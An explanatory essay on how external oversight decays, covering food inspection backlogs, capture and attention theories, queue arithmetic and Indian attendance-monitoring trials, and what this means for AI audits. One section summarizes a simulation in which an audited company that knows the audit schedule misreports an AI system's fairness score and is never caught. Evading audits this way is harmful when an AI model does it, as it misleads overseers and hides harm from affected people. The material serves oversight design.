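# Why external oversight regimes decay over time and what that means for AI audits

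## What external oversight is and what counts as decay

An external oversight regime is a standing arrangement in which an outside body checks an organization, called the auditee, and the findings are supposed to have consequences. Examples include food inspections, audits of listed companies' accounts and official visits to nursing homes. Some regimes keep working for decades, but others weaken while the law behind them stays in force. Outsiders can easily miss the change because the visits and reports continue.

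### One check, step by step

A check has six steps. The auditee has a duty to submit to the check. The checker gets access, measures something and writes a report. Somebody with authority then reviews the report, and a consequence follows if something is wrong. The Boar's Head deli-meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, is a useful example because a 2024 outbreak of listeriosis (a dangerous bacterial infection) led officials to go back over its records.

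The duty came from federal law. A meat plant needs a grant of inspection from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, and Jarratt had held one since 1984. Plants that make ready-to-eat meat must also control the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*, and Jarratt relied on cleaning alone. Virginia's state inspectors had access to the plant under an agreement to work there on the federal agency's behalf. They mostly inspected by eye, for instance checking the equipment before the day's production began. Federal laboratories also tested samples every month, the highest rate the agency uses, but still missed the plant's *Listeria* problem, according to *Food Safety and Inspection Service reports on Boar's Head investigation* (Beach, 2025).

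FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) shows that the inspectors did record problems from 2022 on, including meat and fat left on machines from the day before, condensation dripping onto exposed product, and broken flooring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that they also noted live beetles in a hallway in autumn 2022. Each time, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, and it kept operating.

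The weak point was review, where somebody has to notice that many small violations add up to one large failure. District offices can order an in-depth assessment of a plant, for example when it appears on a monthly list of plants with high violation rates. FSIS concluded afterwards that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognize such patterns. The serious consequence is suspending inspection, which stops production because a plant cannot sell uninspected meat. FSIS suspended inspection on the liverwurst line on July 25, 2024, and across the whole plant four days later. The outbreak sickened 61 people, ten of whom died. When Boar's Head moved to reopen the plant, federal inspectors took over from state inspectors, with 90 days of heightened monitoring, according to Food Safety Magazine.

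### Who checks, and what the words mean

An audit is a structured check of an organization's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. An inspection is a direct examination of a site, product or process, usually by a public official. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation can be part of an audit but cannot replace one, because a model's test scores don't measure how well the company protects the model from theft.

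*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and sorts them by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires conducts the audit. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body conducts it. That body may be a public agency (as with nursing homes), a private firm (as with children's toys) or a nonprofit. For example, Facebook hired the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

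Who does the checking usually determines who pays for it. Public inspectors are paid from a public budget, while private auditors often collect their fee from the auditee. Raji and colleagues note that some people would not call an audit funded this way "external". Payment by the auditee is one possible route to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

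### Four forms of decay

Decay is a lasting decline in a regime's ability to find and correct problems while its legal duties stay the same or grow. Outsiders can see four forms of it: backlogs, loss of staff, sidelining, and audits done only as a formality.

A backlog is a set of overdue checks or of findings that await a decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers most American food other than meat and poultry, has a large one. A 2011 law requires it to inspect high-risk food plants at least every three years and other plants at least every five. *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA nearly met its domestic targets in fiscal years 2018 and 2019. During the pandemic, FDA missed the deadline for 40 percent of the high-risk plants due in 2020 and 49 percent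 of those due in 2021, and each missed plant was added to the next year's list.

A drop in inspections during a pandemic is not in itself decay, but the drop in FDA's food plant inspections counts as decay because the old rate did not return. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), by the inspector general of FDA's parent department (HHS OIG), reports that FDA inspected an average of 17.3 percent of plants a year before the pandemic and 13.5 percent in 2023, two years after normal inspections resumed. The number of plants had grown by about 5,000 since 2017. FDA needed to do roughly 18,000 inspections a year to keep to the legal schedule and was doing a little over 10,000.

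When an oversight body loses staff, it loses experience as well as headcount. In July 2024, the FDA had 432 investigators, 90 percent of its staffing ceiling. Officials told GAO that nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire and that a new investigator takes about two years to train.

Sidelining leaves an overseer in existence but removes its access, independence, authority or audience. An inspectorate that must now ask the auditee's permission to enter is an obvious case. Losing an audience is subtler, and GAO's dealings with FDA come close to this. In January 2015 GAO recommended that FDA work out how many foreign food inspections would be enough. FDA finished the analysis in May 2023 but did not send it to Congress or use the number in its planning, and said in August 2024 that it would do nothing further. GAO can only recommend, so nobody took a power away from it, but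 the practical result was much the same as if someone had.

A pro forma audit is complete on paper but would not reveal a serious problem, even if the auditor acts in good faith. In the extreme case, a check counts even though it never took place. Nearly one in three of the domestic inspections that FDA counted toward its targets from 2018 to 2023 were attempts, in which the investigator arrived but could not inspect, often because the plant was idle or out of business. FDA defends these visits as a way to keep its list of plants accurate, which is true for the closed plants. But HHS OIG found that of the 8,732 seasonal or temporarily idle plants that investigators tried to inspect from 2017 to 2023, 88 percent received no physical inspection later in that period.

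One form of decay can lead to another. GAO documented the first steps at FDA, where hiring does not outpace departures, outbreaks pull the remaining investigators off routine inspections, and overdue inspections pile up. The later steps are more conjectural, and the FDA record does not establish the full cycle. An agency far behind schedule has a strong reason to shorten its inspections, and FDA has begun a pilot of one-day inspections. Former officials quoted in *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) said these are not equivalent to traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems. By FDA's own account, however, a routine domestic inspection takes one to four days, so a one-day inspection is not necessarily superficial. If shorter inspections find less, the overseer has less to show its superiors, and its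 budget and standing become harder to defend. Good staff then have another reason to leave, which would start the cycle again.

### What decay is not

Some regimes were weak from the start. The 2011 law also set a target for foreign food inspections, which rose to 19,200 a year by 2016. The most that FDA completed in any year from 2018 to 2023 was 1,727, about 9 percent of the target, and its officials call the target unachievable. Missing it is not a sign of decay, because the regime was not strong to begin with. But a weak regime can still get weaker. Foreign food inspections have fallen nearly 35 percent since 2019, according to Perrone. In *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, Waldman and Roberts (2025) report that about two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed recent staff cuts. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected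 in 7 years* (August 2026) gives an example of a long gap between inspections, at a Mexican farm tied to a nationwide outbreak of a parasitic illness. Nobody can know whether an inspection would have prevented the outbreak.

Open repeal also differs from decay. If Congress struck the three-year rule from the statute, there would be fewer inspections, perhaps with bad results, but anyone could read the change and hold the people who voted for it responsible. When oversight decays, the rule stays in the statute and the public goes on relying on it.

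Decay is hardest to distinguish from a justified reduction, where an overseer checks less because the risk has fallen or because another tool works better. The three- and five-year intervals already follow this logic, with fewer visits where less can go wrong. Susan Mayne, FDA's former food director, made a broader version of the argument to Perrone, saying that inspections can never be the only safeguard given the volume of imports, and that FDA also relies on checks at the border and on importers. That position is reasonable, and FDA's 2023 analysis put the optimal level at 4,695 foreign inspections a year in combination with other safety programs, about a quarter of the legal target. The cut would have been a justified reduction if FDA had taken that figure to Congress and then met it. FDA did neither, and it planned 1,008 foreign inspections for 2024 based on what its staff could manage.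 The useful test is therefore whether someone assessed the risk before the checks fell or only made the argument afterwards.

### Why a falling count of violations proves little

FDA found significant violations at 614 domestic food plants in 2004 and at 56 in 2023. Either the plants have become much cleaner or FDA has become much worse at finding violations, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

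A little arithmetic shows why. The number of plants with recorded violations, V, is a product:

V = N × p × d

Here N is the number of plants inspected, p is the share of them that actually have a serious violation, and d is the chance that an inspector finds the violation and classifies it as serious. According to HHS OIG figures, N fell by 19 percent from 2017 to 2023, while V fell by 75 percent, from 222 to 56. Fewer inspections explain only a small part of the drop. The rest comes from a fall in p × d, from 1.76 percent to 0.55 percent. Inspection records cannot be used to separate the two factors, because inspectors observe only their product.

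The share of inspected plants that were high-risk also fell, from about 55 percent in 2017 to about 42 percent in 2022 and 2023. Even if every serious violation had occurred in a high-risk plant, that shift would lower the rate by less than a quarter, but the rate fell by more than half. HHS OIG suggested other possible causes, including unclear rules on what to report and inspection protocols that had not kept up with new products, and recommended that FDA investigate the cause. FDA agreed, but as of July 2026 HHS OIG still listed the recommendation as unimplemented.

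Measures that an overseer chooses for itself have a similar weakness. FDA reported reviewing 98 percent of its most serious violations in fiscal year 2023, above its target of 80 percent. HHS OIG checked whether an investigator had returned to the plant within six months of the original inspection, and found that none had for 91 percent of serious violations from earlier years. FDA disputes that figure because its own method excludes the time it spends on advisory and enforcement actions. Both figures can be correct, but only OIG's measures whether anyone went back to the plant.

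The solution is to look at outcomes that neither the auditor nor the auditee controls. At Jarratt these were illnesses. Health officials traced the cases to deli meat, Maryland's health department found Listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and genetic sequencing matched it to the outbreak strain. In the same week, federal officers took 81 samples inside the plant, and 80 came back negative. The officers had arrived two days before sampling began, so the plant may have had time to clean. Outcomes like these arrive late, are rare, and depend on someone else's surveillance working well. A back-check, meaning an independent repeat of part of an audit to test the auditor, is quicker and does not depend on people falling ill.

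### AI audits and the evidence on durability

An AI audit has more to examine than a food inspection does, and what it examines changes faster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a full audit of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). It would cover the models, the security that protects them from theft and tampering, and the way the company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models that only its own staff use. Auditors would need non-public material such as model internals, training records and interviews with employees. A meat plant changes little from month to month, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company may become misleading "within days or weeks". An AI audit regime therefore has to repeat its work constantly to keep its conclusions current,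 so losing staff or access would damage it sooner than it would a food inspection regime. Legislatures have only begun to require AI audits, so most of the evidence about how well they will last has to come from older regimes.

That evidence comes in several kinds. Formal models show how oversight would weaken under certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. In field experiments, researchers change the rules for randomly chosen auditors or auditees and compare the results. This isolates causes well, but most experiments run for only a few years. In natural experiments, an event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some groups and not others. Official records and inquiries cover a regime in detail over decades, but seldom offer a comparison. The first audit mandates for technology companies are the closest match to AI, but have the shortest history.

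All of this evidence is skewed toward failures. FSIS combed through Jarratt's records because people had died, and no comparable review exists for a plant where nothing happened. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the oversight regimes themselves often began only after major disasters. Jarratt had repeated sanitation violations before its outbreak, but other plants may have had records just as bad and made nobody ill. FSIS extended its review to other Boar's Head plants, but that is not a comparison with similar plants that stayed safe. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether repeated violations are a strong warning sign or common in meat plants.

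## Theories and models of why oversight weakens

Political scientists and economists have offered explanations for regulatory decline since the 1950s, and these explanations lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks inspectors grow too close to the companies they inspect will want to move them on quickly, while someone who thinks inspectors fear public criticism may want to give them longer and more secure appointments. The choice of remedy should therefore depend on which theories' predictions hold up, and predictions from some of the most famous theories have been poor.

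### Old age and capture

The best-known early account is Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Its premise is that public campaigns against an industry lead to the creation of regulatory agencies, and that such campaigns don't last. Bernstein divided an agency's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In youth, the staff pursue the industry energetically. Then the public loses interest, and most of the people who still deal with the agency every day are from the industry. The staff settle into routine and end up protecting the companies. If Bernstein was right, older agencies should have less political support, closer ties to industry and more rigid habits than young ones.

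Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, used the full histories of eight agencies to test whether agencies decline as they age. The agencies did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured or become more rigid. The sample is small, and some agencies may well have declined. But the result counts against age itself as a general cause, so a regime's age alone tells us little about whether it has weakened. Bernstein had already noted the lack of evidence in *The Regulatory Process* (1961), complaining that scholars had rarely studied what regulation did to companies or consumers.

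The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. He reasoned that governments can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping out new rivals or fixing prices. A company may have a lot at stake in one rule, while each voter has little at stake and doesn't have time to study every rule. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

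Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States allowed heavier trucks where more farms had trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so trucks were less of a threat to railroads) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The results are also open to interpretation, because a legislature that cared only about the public might have listened to farmers and protected bad roads too, although it is harder to see why it would have cared about the length of rail journeys.

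Stigler's theory describes regimes that serve the industry from the start, so it does not predict decay. Weingast (1978) pointed out in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* that finding a captured agency at one moment therefore cannot settle whether Stigler or Bernstein was right. To settle it, researchers have to follow the agency over its whole life.

Capture theory has also supplied an argument for abolishing oversight, since a regime that serves the industry at the public's expense may be worse than none. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, accept that argument for some cases and give a simple way to identify them. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C what the public loses because of capture. In the simplest case, the regulation is worth keeping as long as

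B − K − C > 0

Suppose a regime's benefits are 100 and its costs are 40. If capture wastes 30, the public still gains 30, and the sensible response is to repair the regime. If capture wastes 70, the public loses 10, and repeal is better than leaving the regime as it is. Moss and Carpenter call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture, and they suspect that strong capture is rare. That is more a judgment than a finding, because nobody can measure the waste from capture very precisely.

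Moss and Carpenter also think that people diagnose capture too easily, because every regulatory decision benefits somebody. In 1927, for instance, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Later writers attributed this to existing broadcasters who wanted to keep out competitors. But according to Moss and Carpenter, there is no evidence of improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

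### Repeated dealings and promised jobs

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models how an interest group and an agency can sustain a corrupt bargain, which neither Bernstein nor Stigler explained. The two cannot write an enforceable contract that trades leniency for favors, so either could take the benefit and break its promise. In Martimort's model, each keeps its promises because it expects to deal with the other again and wants the arrangement to continue.

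A stripped-down calculation, much simpler than Martimort's model, shows the logic. Suppose lenient treatment is worth L to a company in each round, and the company owes the official a reward R afterwards. If the company doesn't pay, no official will ever trust it again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the company puts on the next round compared with this one. Paying costs R now and preserves a gain of L − R in every later round, so the company will pay if

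R ≤ δ(L − R) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to R ≤ δL

If leniency is worth $100,000 and δ is 0.9, the company can credibly promise up to $90,000. If δ is 0.3, perhaps because the next check is many years away, it can credibly promise only $30,000, which may be too little to tempt anyone.

The testable prediction is that collusion should be more common where the same parties meet often and expect to keep meeting. This is also the usual argument for rotation, replacing the person or firm that checks an auditee after a set time. In Martimort's model of why regulation becomes less efficient over the years, the long-run outcome depends on how patient the company, the regulator and the politicians above them are, and on what each of them knows, so decline is not automatic. Regulatory institutions can also limit the interest group's influence.

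Rotation may not be enough, however, if companies can reward officials after they leave. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, modeled a company that deals with a long series of officials, each of whom serves only briefly. In each round the company wants approval for a new product that will earn it G. With probability q the product is unsafe and will cause damage D. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that

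D > G > qD

An unsafe product therefore does more harm than good, but approving a product is worthwhile on average when nobody knows whether it is safe. With G = 10, D = 50 and q = 10 percent, for example, the expected damage is 5, which is less than G. The government will therefore approve the product unless the official reports evidence of danger. An official who hides such evidence files the same report as one who found none, so the government approves the unsafe product and society loses 40.

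A bribe can buy that silence, but bribes are secret, so the next official doesn't know whether the company paid the last one. Hiring is public, so when a company hires a lenient official, later officials can see that leniency can lead to a job. Nobody has to say anything that a prosecutor could use, and the company can claim that it hired the person for their expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz find that this unspoken promise of a job works only if the company is patient enough and expects to face the agency again.

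A ban on such jobs would stop this, but industry would lose people who understand the rules, and the agency might have to pay higher salaries to attract staff. De Chiara and Schwarz generally prefer a conditional ban, which stops officials from joining the company only if they reported no evidence against it. That seems hard on an honest official who had nothing to report because the company was safe. A conditional ban also works less well where the company's conduct affects safety, because the company then has a reason to underinvest in safety so that it can hire officials more often.

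The evidence on such jobs is mixed. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other researchers cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The favoritism was smaller when hiring was unlikely, for example in a recession. But Kempf found in 2020 that the more accurate credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to get jobs at the banks whose securities they rated. Outside employers can reward competence as well as leniency, so a theory that considers only leniency will overstate the danger.

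### Fading attention

Another family of explanations concerns public attention. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle." A problem exists for years while only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become optimistic that the government can fix it. Enthusiasm drops as they realize what a solution would cost, and eventually a different problem takes over the news. Downs thought that the agencies and programs created during the excitement usually survive this decline and often go on doing some good.

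John Coffee, a law professor, made a similar argument about finance in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a paper about the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as memory fades. Investors are numerous and scattered, while banks are few and well organized. A crash temporarily gives politicians an incentive to act for the investors. Once markets recover, the banks are again the only ones paying close attention, and they can press for exemptions, delays and a smaller budget for the regulator.

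On this account, the strictness of oversight should depend on how long ago the last disaster was, regardless of the agency's age. A new scandal should also be able to revive a captured agency, which Bernstein's life cycle does not allow for. Weingast formalized the same idea in a model of a legislature where politicians reward whichever groups affect their elections. When the mass movement behind an agency fades, the industry comes to dominate, and if the public starts voting on the issue again, the process reverses.

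To test the model, Weingast looked at the budgets that Congress gave to federal regulators of consumer products, workplace safety, competition, food and drugs, and nuclear power. Weingast reasoned that serving a scattered public costs an agency more than serving an organized industry, so a change in Congress's intentions should appear in the budget. The model fit best in every case except the Food and Drug Administration, where none of the competing theories did well. Weingast called these results tentative, and a budget is only an indirect sign of how strict an agency is. A study of mine safety by Gordon and Hafer provides more direct support. As Moss and Carpenter summarize it, changes in political leadership and in public concern about mine accidents affected enforcement in ways that industry influence could not explain.

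### Fear of complaint

An official can also go easy on a company without wanting anything from it. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, assumes that regulators want to do a good job but also care about their reputations, which a mistake hurts only if somebody publicizes it. Companies complain loudly about harsh mistakes but keep quiet about lenient ones, so leniency is safer for a regulator's reputation.

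In Leaver's model, a regulator sets prices for an electric utility whose costs are either low or high. The regulator should cut prices if costs are low and leave prices alone if costs are high, but only the utility knows its costs for certain. Able regulators guess right more often than weaker ones, and outsiders, such as future employers or professional peers, try to work out how able a regulator is.

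Suppose half of all regulators are able, and that able ones guess right 90 percent of the time and weaker ones 60 percent. If all of them act on their best guess, outsiders who see a tough decision turn out to be correct will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 percent. If it turns out to be a mistake, they will put it at 20 percent. After a lenient decision they learn nothing about whether it was right, so they stay at 50 percent. A weaker regulator who is tough can therefore expect an average rating of

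0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

Being lenient gives 50 percent, which is more than the weaker regulator can expect from being tough. An able regulator can expect 56 percent from being tough, so it has no such reason to be lenient. Weaker regulators who care enough about their reputations will sometimes leave prices alone even when they believe costs are low. The bias disappears in the model if outsiders learn about lenient mistakes as well as tough ones, because leniency then no longer conceals a regulator's mistakes.

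Leaver's theory is a useful rival to capture because the two have opposite implications for how long officials should serve. Under capture, long terms are dangerous. The economist Jean Tirole had suggested that collusion deepens over a long relationship, since trust allows higher stakes and each side can threaten to expose the other's past favors. Leaver's theory implies that short terms are the danger, because an official who will soon need another job worries more about reputation.

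Leaver tested this on 99 privately owned electric utilities in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990. State commissions set these companies' prices through formal reviews, and commissioners' legal terms varied by state. When a utility's costs fall, a tough commission should open a review to lower its prices. Leaver's theory predicts more such reviews where terms are longer, while capture theory predicts fewer.

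The raw figures were consistent with Leaver's argument. Five states changed their terms during the period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of their utilities facing a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept long terms throughout, the share fell from 57 percent to about 25 percent. The extra drop of 26 percentage points is large, but with so few states it was only weakly statistically significant.

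Leaver then controlled for differences between the companies, the commissions and the states. Lengthening a term from five to six years raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where costs had fallen most, and had no effect where costs had risen most. This would be expected if commissioners with longer terms are more willing to be tough when toughness is correct. Residential prices were also about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower where terms were a year longer. The records didn't consistently show who had requested each review, but if utilities had requested the extra ones, prices should have gone up.

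Experience could also explain the result, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. This weakens the experience explanation, though Leaver acknowledges that a proper test would follow individual commissioners over time. The data contradict the prediction that longer terms make regulators softer, but they don't show that companies never buy influence, because a company may find complaining cheaper. The theory explains decay only if something changes, for example if officials' jobs become less secure or the groups that used to object to leniency stop paying attention.

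### Backlogs and queues

A regime can also weaken while everyone in it is honest and brave, simply because there is more work than staff. The arithmetic is

backlog after t years = starting backlog + (checks due per year − checks done per year) × t

An agency with 20 inspectors who each do 50 checks a year would exactly keep up with 1,000 checks due annually. If it lost 19 percent of its capacity, a little under four inspectors, it would do only 810 checks a year, and the backlog would grow by 190 a year to reach 950 after five years. Capacity can fall much more abruptly than this, as it did at a savings-and-loan regulator in the 1980s.

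If the agency then gets its old staff back, it can do 1,000 checks a year again, but the backlog stays at 950. Reducing it takes more capacity than the agency originally had. With 10 percent more, it could do 1,100 checks a year, including 100 from the backlog, and would need nine and a half years to clear what built up in five. That would require expanding from 810 checks a year to 1,100, a 36 percent increase that a legislature may find hard to accept from an agency that is already behind.

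Training makes this worse. If the replacements needed two years of training, as new FDA investigators do, and did no useful checks in that time, the backlog would peak at 1,330. The same surplus would then take more than 13 years to clear it.

The formula works best for complaints and license applications, where every item eventually needs its own decision. It works less well for routine inspections, because a plant that has missed two annual inspections needs only one visit to be up to date. With 1,000 plants and 810 visits a year, the average gap between visits would settle at about 15 months, which would breach the agency's legal duty but not lead to its collapse.

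Delays can also become serious before an agency falls behind on average. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival, with cases arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time. In the long run, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a reviewer who can handle 50 cases a year, this gives:

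| Cases arriving per year | Share of capacity in use | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 5 weeks |
| 45 | 90% | 10 weeks |
| 48 | 96% | 6 months |
| 49 | 98% | 1 year |

The times rise steeply because cases arrive in bunches. A reviewer with spare time can absorb a bunch, but a busy one falls behind and delays every later case. Losing capacity has the same effect. With 45 cases a year, an 8 percent loss of capacity, from 50 to 46, lengthens the average time from 10 weeks to a year. If capacity falls to 45 or below, the queue has no stable length. A real office has several reviewers and can move urgent cases to the front, so its exact numbers will differ, but it will face the same steep rise near full capacity. Some idle staff time keeps findings from going out of date, though it may look wasteful to a budget office.

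### How small losses add up

What a company stands to lose by breaking a rule depends on several things going right for the overseer:

expected penalty = chance of a check × chance of detection × chance of sanction × penalty

If each of the three chances is 50 percent and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $125,000. If each chance then falls by a fifth, to 40 percent, the expected penalty falls by 49 percent, to $64,000. A company that could save $100,000 by cutting a corner would lose money on average before the change but gain afterward. To restore the old deterrent through fines alone, the government would have to nearly double them.

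This calculation assumes that companies know the odds and care only about money. Many comply out of habit, conscience or fear for their reputation, and they may take years to notice that inspections have become rarer. So the calculation probably overstates how fast behavior will change.

Weaker deterrence is another reason to distrust a steady count of violations. If inspectors make a fifth fewer visits and the share of violations they detect per visit also falls by a fifth, they will record only 64 percent as many violations as before. If companies then respond by breaking the rules 56 percent more often, the count would return to its old level.

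### When the auditee knows the routine

The expected-penalty calculation treats every violation as equally likely to be detected, but a company that knows when and how the auditor will look can make detection less likely. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this problem for repeated audits of AI systems, with two European Union laws in mind. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release, and the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish regular reports and undergo annual audits.

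The simulation has 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor first commits to a policy, including which rounds to audit. In each round the company's system has a true score on a fairness measure, and the company reports a score that may differ. If the auditor checks that round, it compares the two and flags any gap too large to be sampling error. The company learns the auditor's schedule at the start and can plan around it, but it does not change its plan midway.

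When audits came every third round, the first audit caught a company that overstated its score by five percentage points in every round. But a company that used its knowledge of the schedule went undetected for all 12 rounds under each of the five audit policies that Burnat and Davidson tried.

They also show more generally that an auditor with a fixed schedule can miss misreporting in two ways. It may not check the round in question, or it may check but have too little data to tell a false report from an unlucky sample. Requiring a minimum amount of data fixes only the second problem. Auditing more often after a suspicious result helps only with the first, and only if the company wasn't planning around the schedule. In some runs, the harm visible to the regulator also fell by about 90 percent because it had shifted to people left out of the reported figures, so a drop in reported harm may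 not mean that total harm fell.

Burnat and Davidson chose some of their numbers to resemble published statistics on online platforms, but the whole study is simulated and is not evidence that any company behaves this way. Their auditor's powers also stay the same throughout. Oversight would decay if a real company started out ignorant of the auditor's habits and learned them over several years, because audits would then find less even with the same law, budget and staff. The undetected company is a worst case because it knew the exact audit dates. Burnat and Davidson expect that choosing the dates at random and keeping them private would remove that certainty, but they have not yet simulated this.

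## Field experiments: monitoring that collapsed and audits that were repaired

Real officials can stop using their oversight powers, whereas a simulated auditor keeps its powers until the simulation ends. Officials in the Indian district of Udaipur stopped using theirs a few months into a trial of attendance monitoring. A later trial in the state of Gujarat took pollution audits that were close to worthless and made them much more accurate.

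### How exemptions undid a scheme in Udaipur

Small government clinics in rural Udaipur provide basic care such as first aid and prenatal care. They are supposed to open six days a week, but a survey in 2002 and 2003 found them closed 56 percent of the time, mostly because the nurse had not come in. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, tested a remedy with the local government and Seva Mandir, a nonprofit that had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by tying pay to attendance.

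Seva Mandir monitored nurses at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse clinics every Monday, when the district required all nurses to be at their posts. Another 39 clinics served as a control group. Monitored nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked machine that printed the date and time. Each month, Seva Mandir sent a list of absences to the health administration, which paid the nurses. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence. If she did this in a second month, the government would suspend her.

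Field officers also made unannounced visits to both groups of clinics. This is how often they found the nurse there on Mondays:

| Period | Monitored clinics | Control clinics |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

By July 2007, attendance at the monitored clinics was down to about 25 percent, below the roughly 35 percent at the control clinics.

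The scheme's weakness was a category called "exempt days". Nurses sometimes had good reasons to be elsewhere, such as a meeting or an immunization drive, and those days counted as attendance. The nurses' supervisors, who worked at a larger health center, were supposed to verify these exemptions. Because the penalty applied only above a threshold, a few exemptions could cancel all of it. For example, a nurse who missed eight of her 12 monitored days in a month should lose eight days' pay. If her supervisor excused two of those absences, she would have missed only six days, exactly half, and would lose nothing.

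The attendance records show that nurses stamped in less and less often, but recorded absences did not rise because more days were marked as exempt or as "machine problems". Reports of fieldwork, which nobody could check, increased, but Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings did not. The supervisors refused to share their lists of exemptions. Seva Mandir sent graphs showing the rise in exemptions to the district's chief medical officer, who had announced the penalties, but the exemptions continued.

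The nurses also sabotaged some of the machines, a few of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp in, and she could delay getting a new one by staying away from the clinic. Seva Mandir changed that rule in September 2007, after the trial period. Nurses could break machines on their own, but their supervisors had to at least tolerate the exempt days.

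Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials wanted to avoid a fight. The head of the district had proposed the penalties, but the health officials had to deal with the angry nurses. Openly canceling a scheme that asked nurses to come in only half the time would have been embarrassing, while exemptions kept everyone within the rules. This is an inference from the pattern, since nobody recorded the officials' reasons. It fits Leaver's argument that officials become lenient when only strictness draws complaints. Few patients used the clinics, and their numbers did not rise even when nurses' attendance improved, so patients put little pressure on officials to be strict.

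The size of the early improvement is uncertain. Field officers made no checks at the control clinics until September 2006 and very few that month, so the control figure for the first period comes mostly from the autumn. They made only 71 Monday visits to control clinics in the whole trial. After adjustment for the day of the week, the early difference on Mondays was 28 percentage points, but plausible values range from about zero to 57. The later decline is better established because the daily attendance records show it too.

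Results were weaker at clinics with two nurses. Seva Mandir monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 of these clinics and used 12 others as controls. Over the whole trial, monitored nurses were 14 percentage points more likely to be present on monitored days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect grew at first, perhaps because most of these nurses were new and on temporary contracts, but it had also vanished by the end.

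### Better data, same reluctance in Karnataka

The state of Karnataka later tried to limit supervisors' discretion. Its health department put fingerprint readers in 140 health centers, chosen at random from 322, and had staff scan their thumbs when they arrived and left. It planned to deduct unexplained absences from paid leave, which staff valued because they could exchange unused days for cash. Doctors could have five exempt days a month, nurses two and other staff three. Further exemptions needed approval from a more senior official, and the state repeatedly told those officials to grant them rarely.

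*The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) reports that the officials approved most of the doctors' requests anyway, and that the state never deducted the leave. An earlier version of the study, *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014), describes how hard a deduction would have been. The state had to send a written notice and wait for an explanation. Then a local official had to debit the leave, and for the most valuable kind had to present the case to a director in the state capital, who would forward it to a different department. The head of the program held three video conferences to scold local officials about attendance, with no visible effect.

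Even so, medical staff were present about 15 percent more often than in the control group, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. The improvement came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, while doctors' attendance did not detectably change. So monitoring can have some effect without formal penalties, perhaps because people dislike being seen as truants. The effect held for about ten months and then shrank somewhat. By then the official who started the program had left, and the researchers were less involved in running it.

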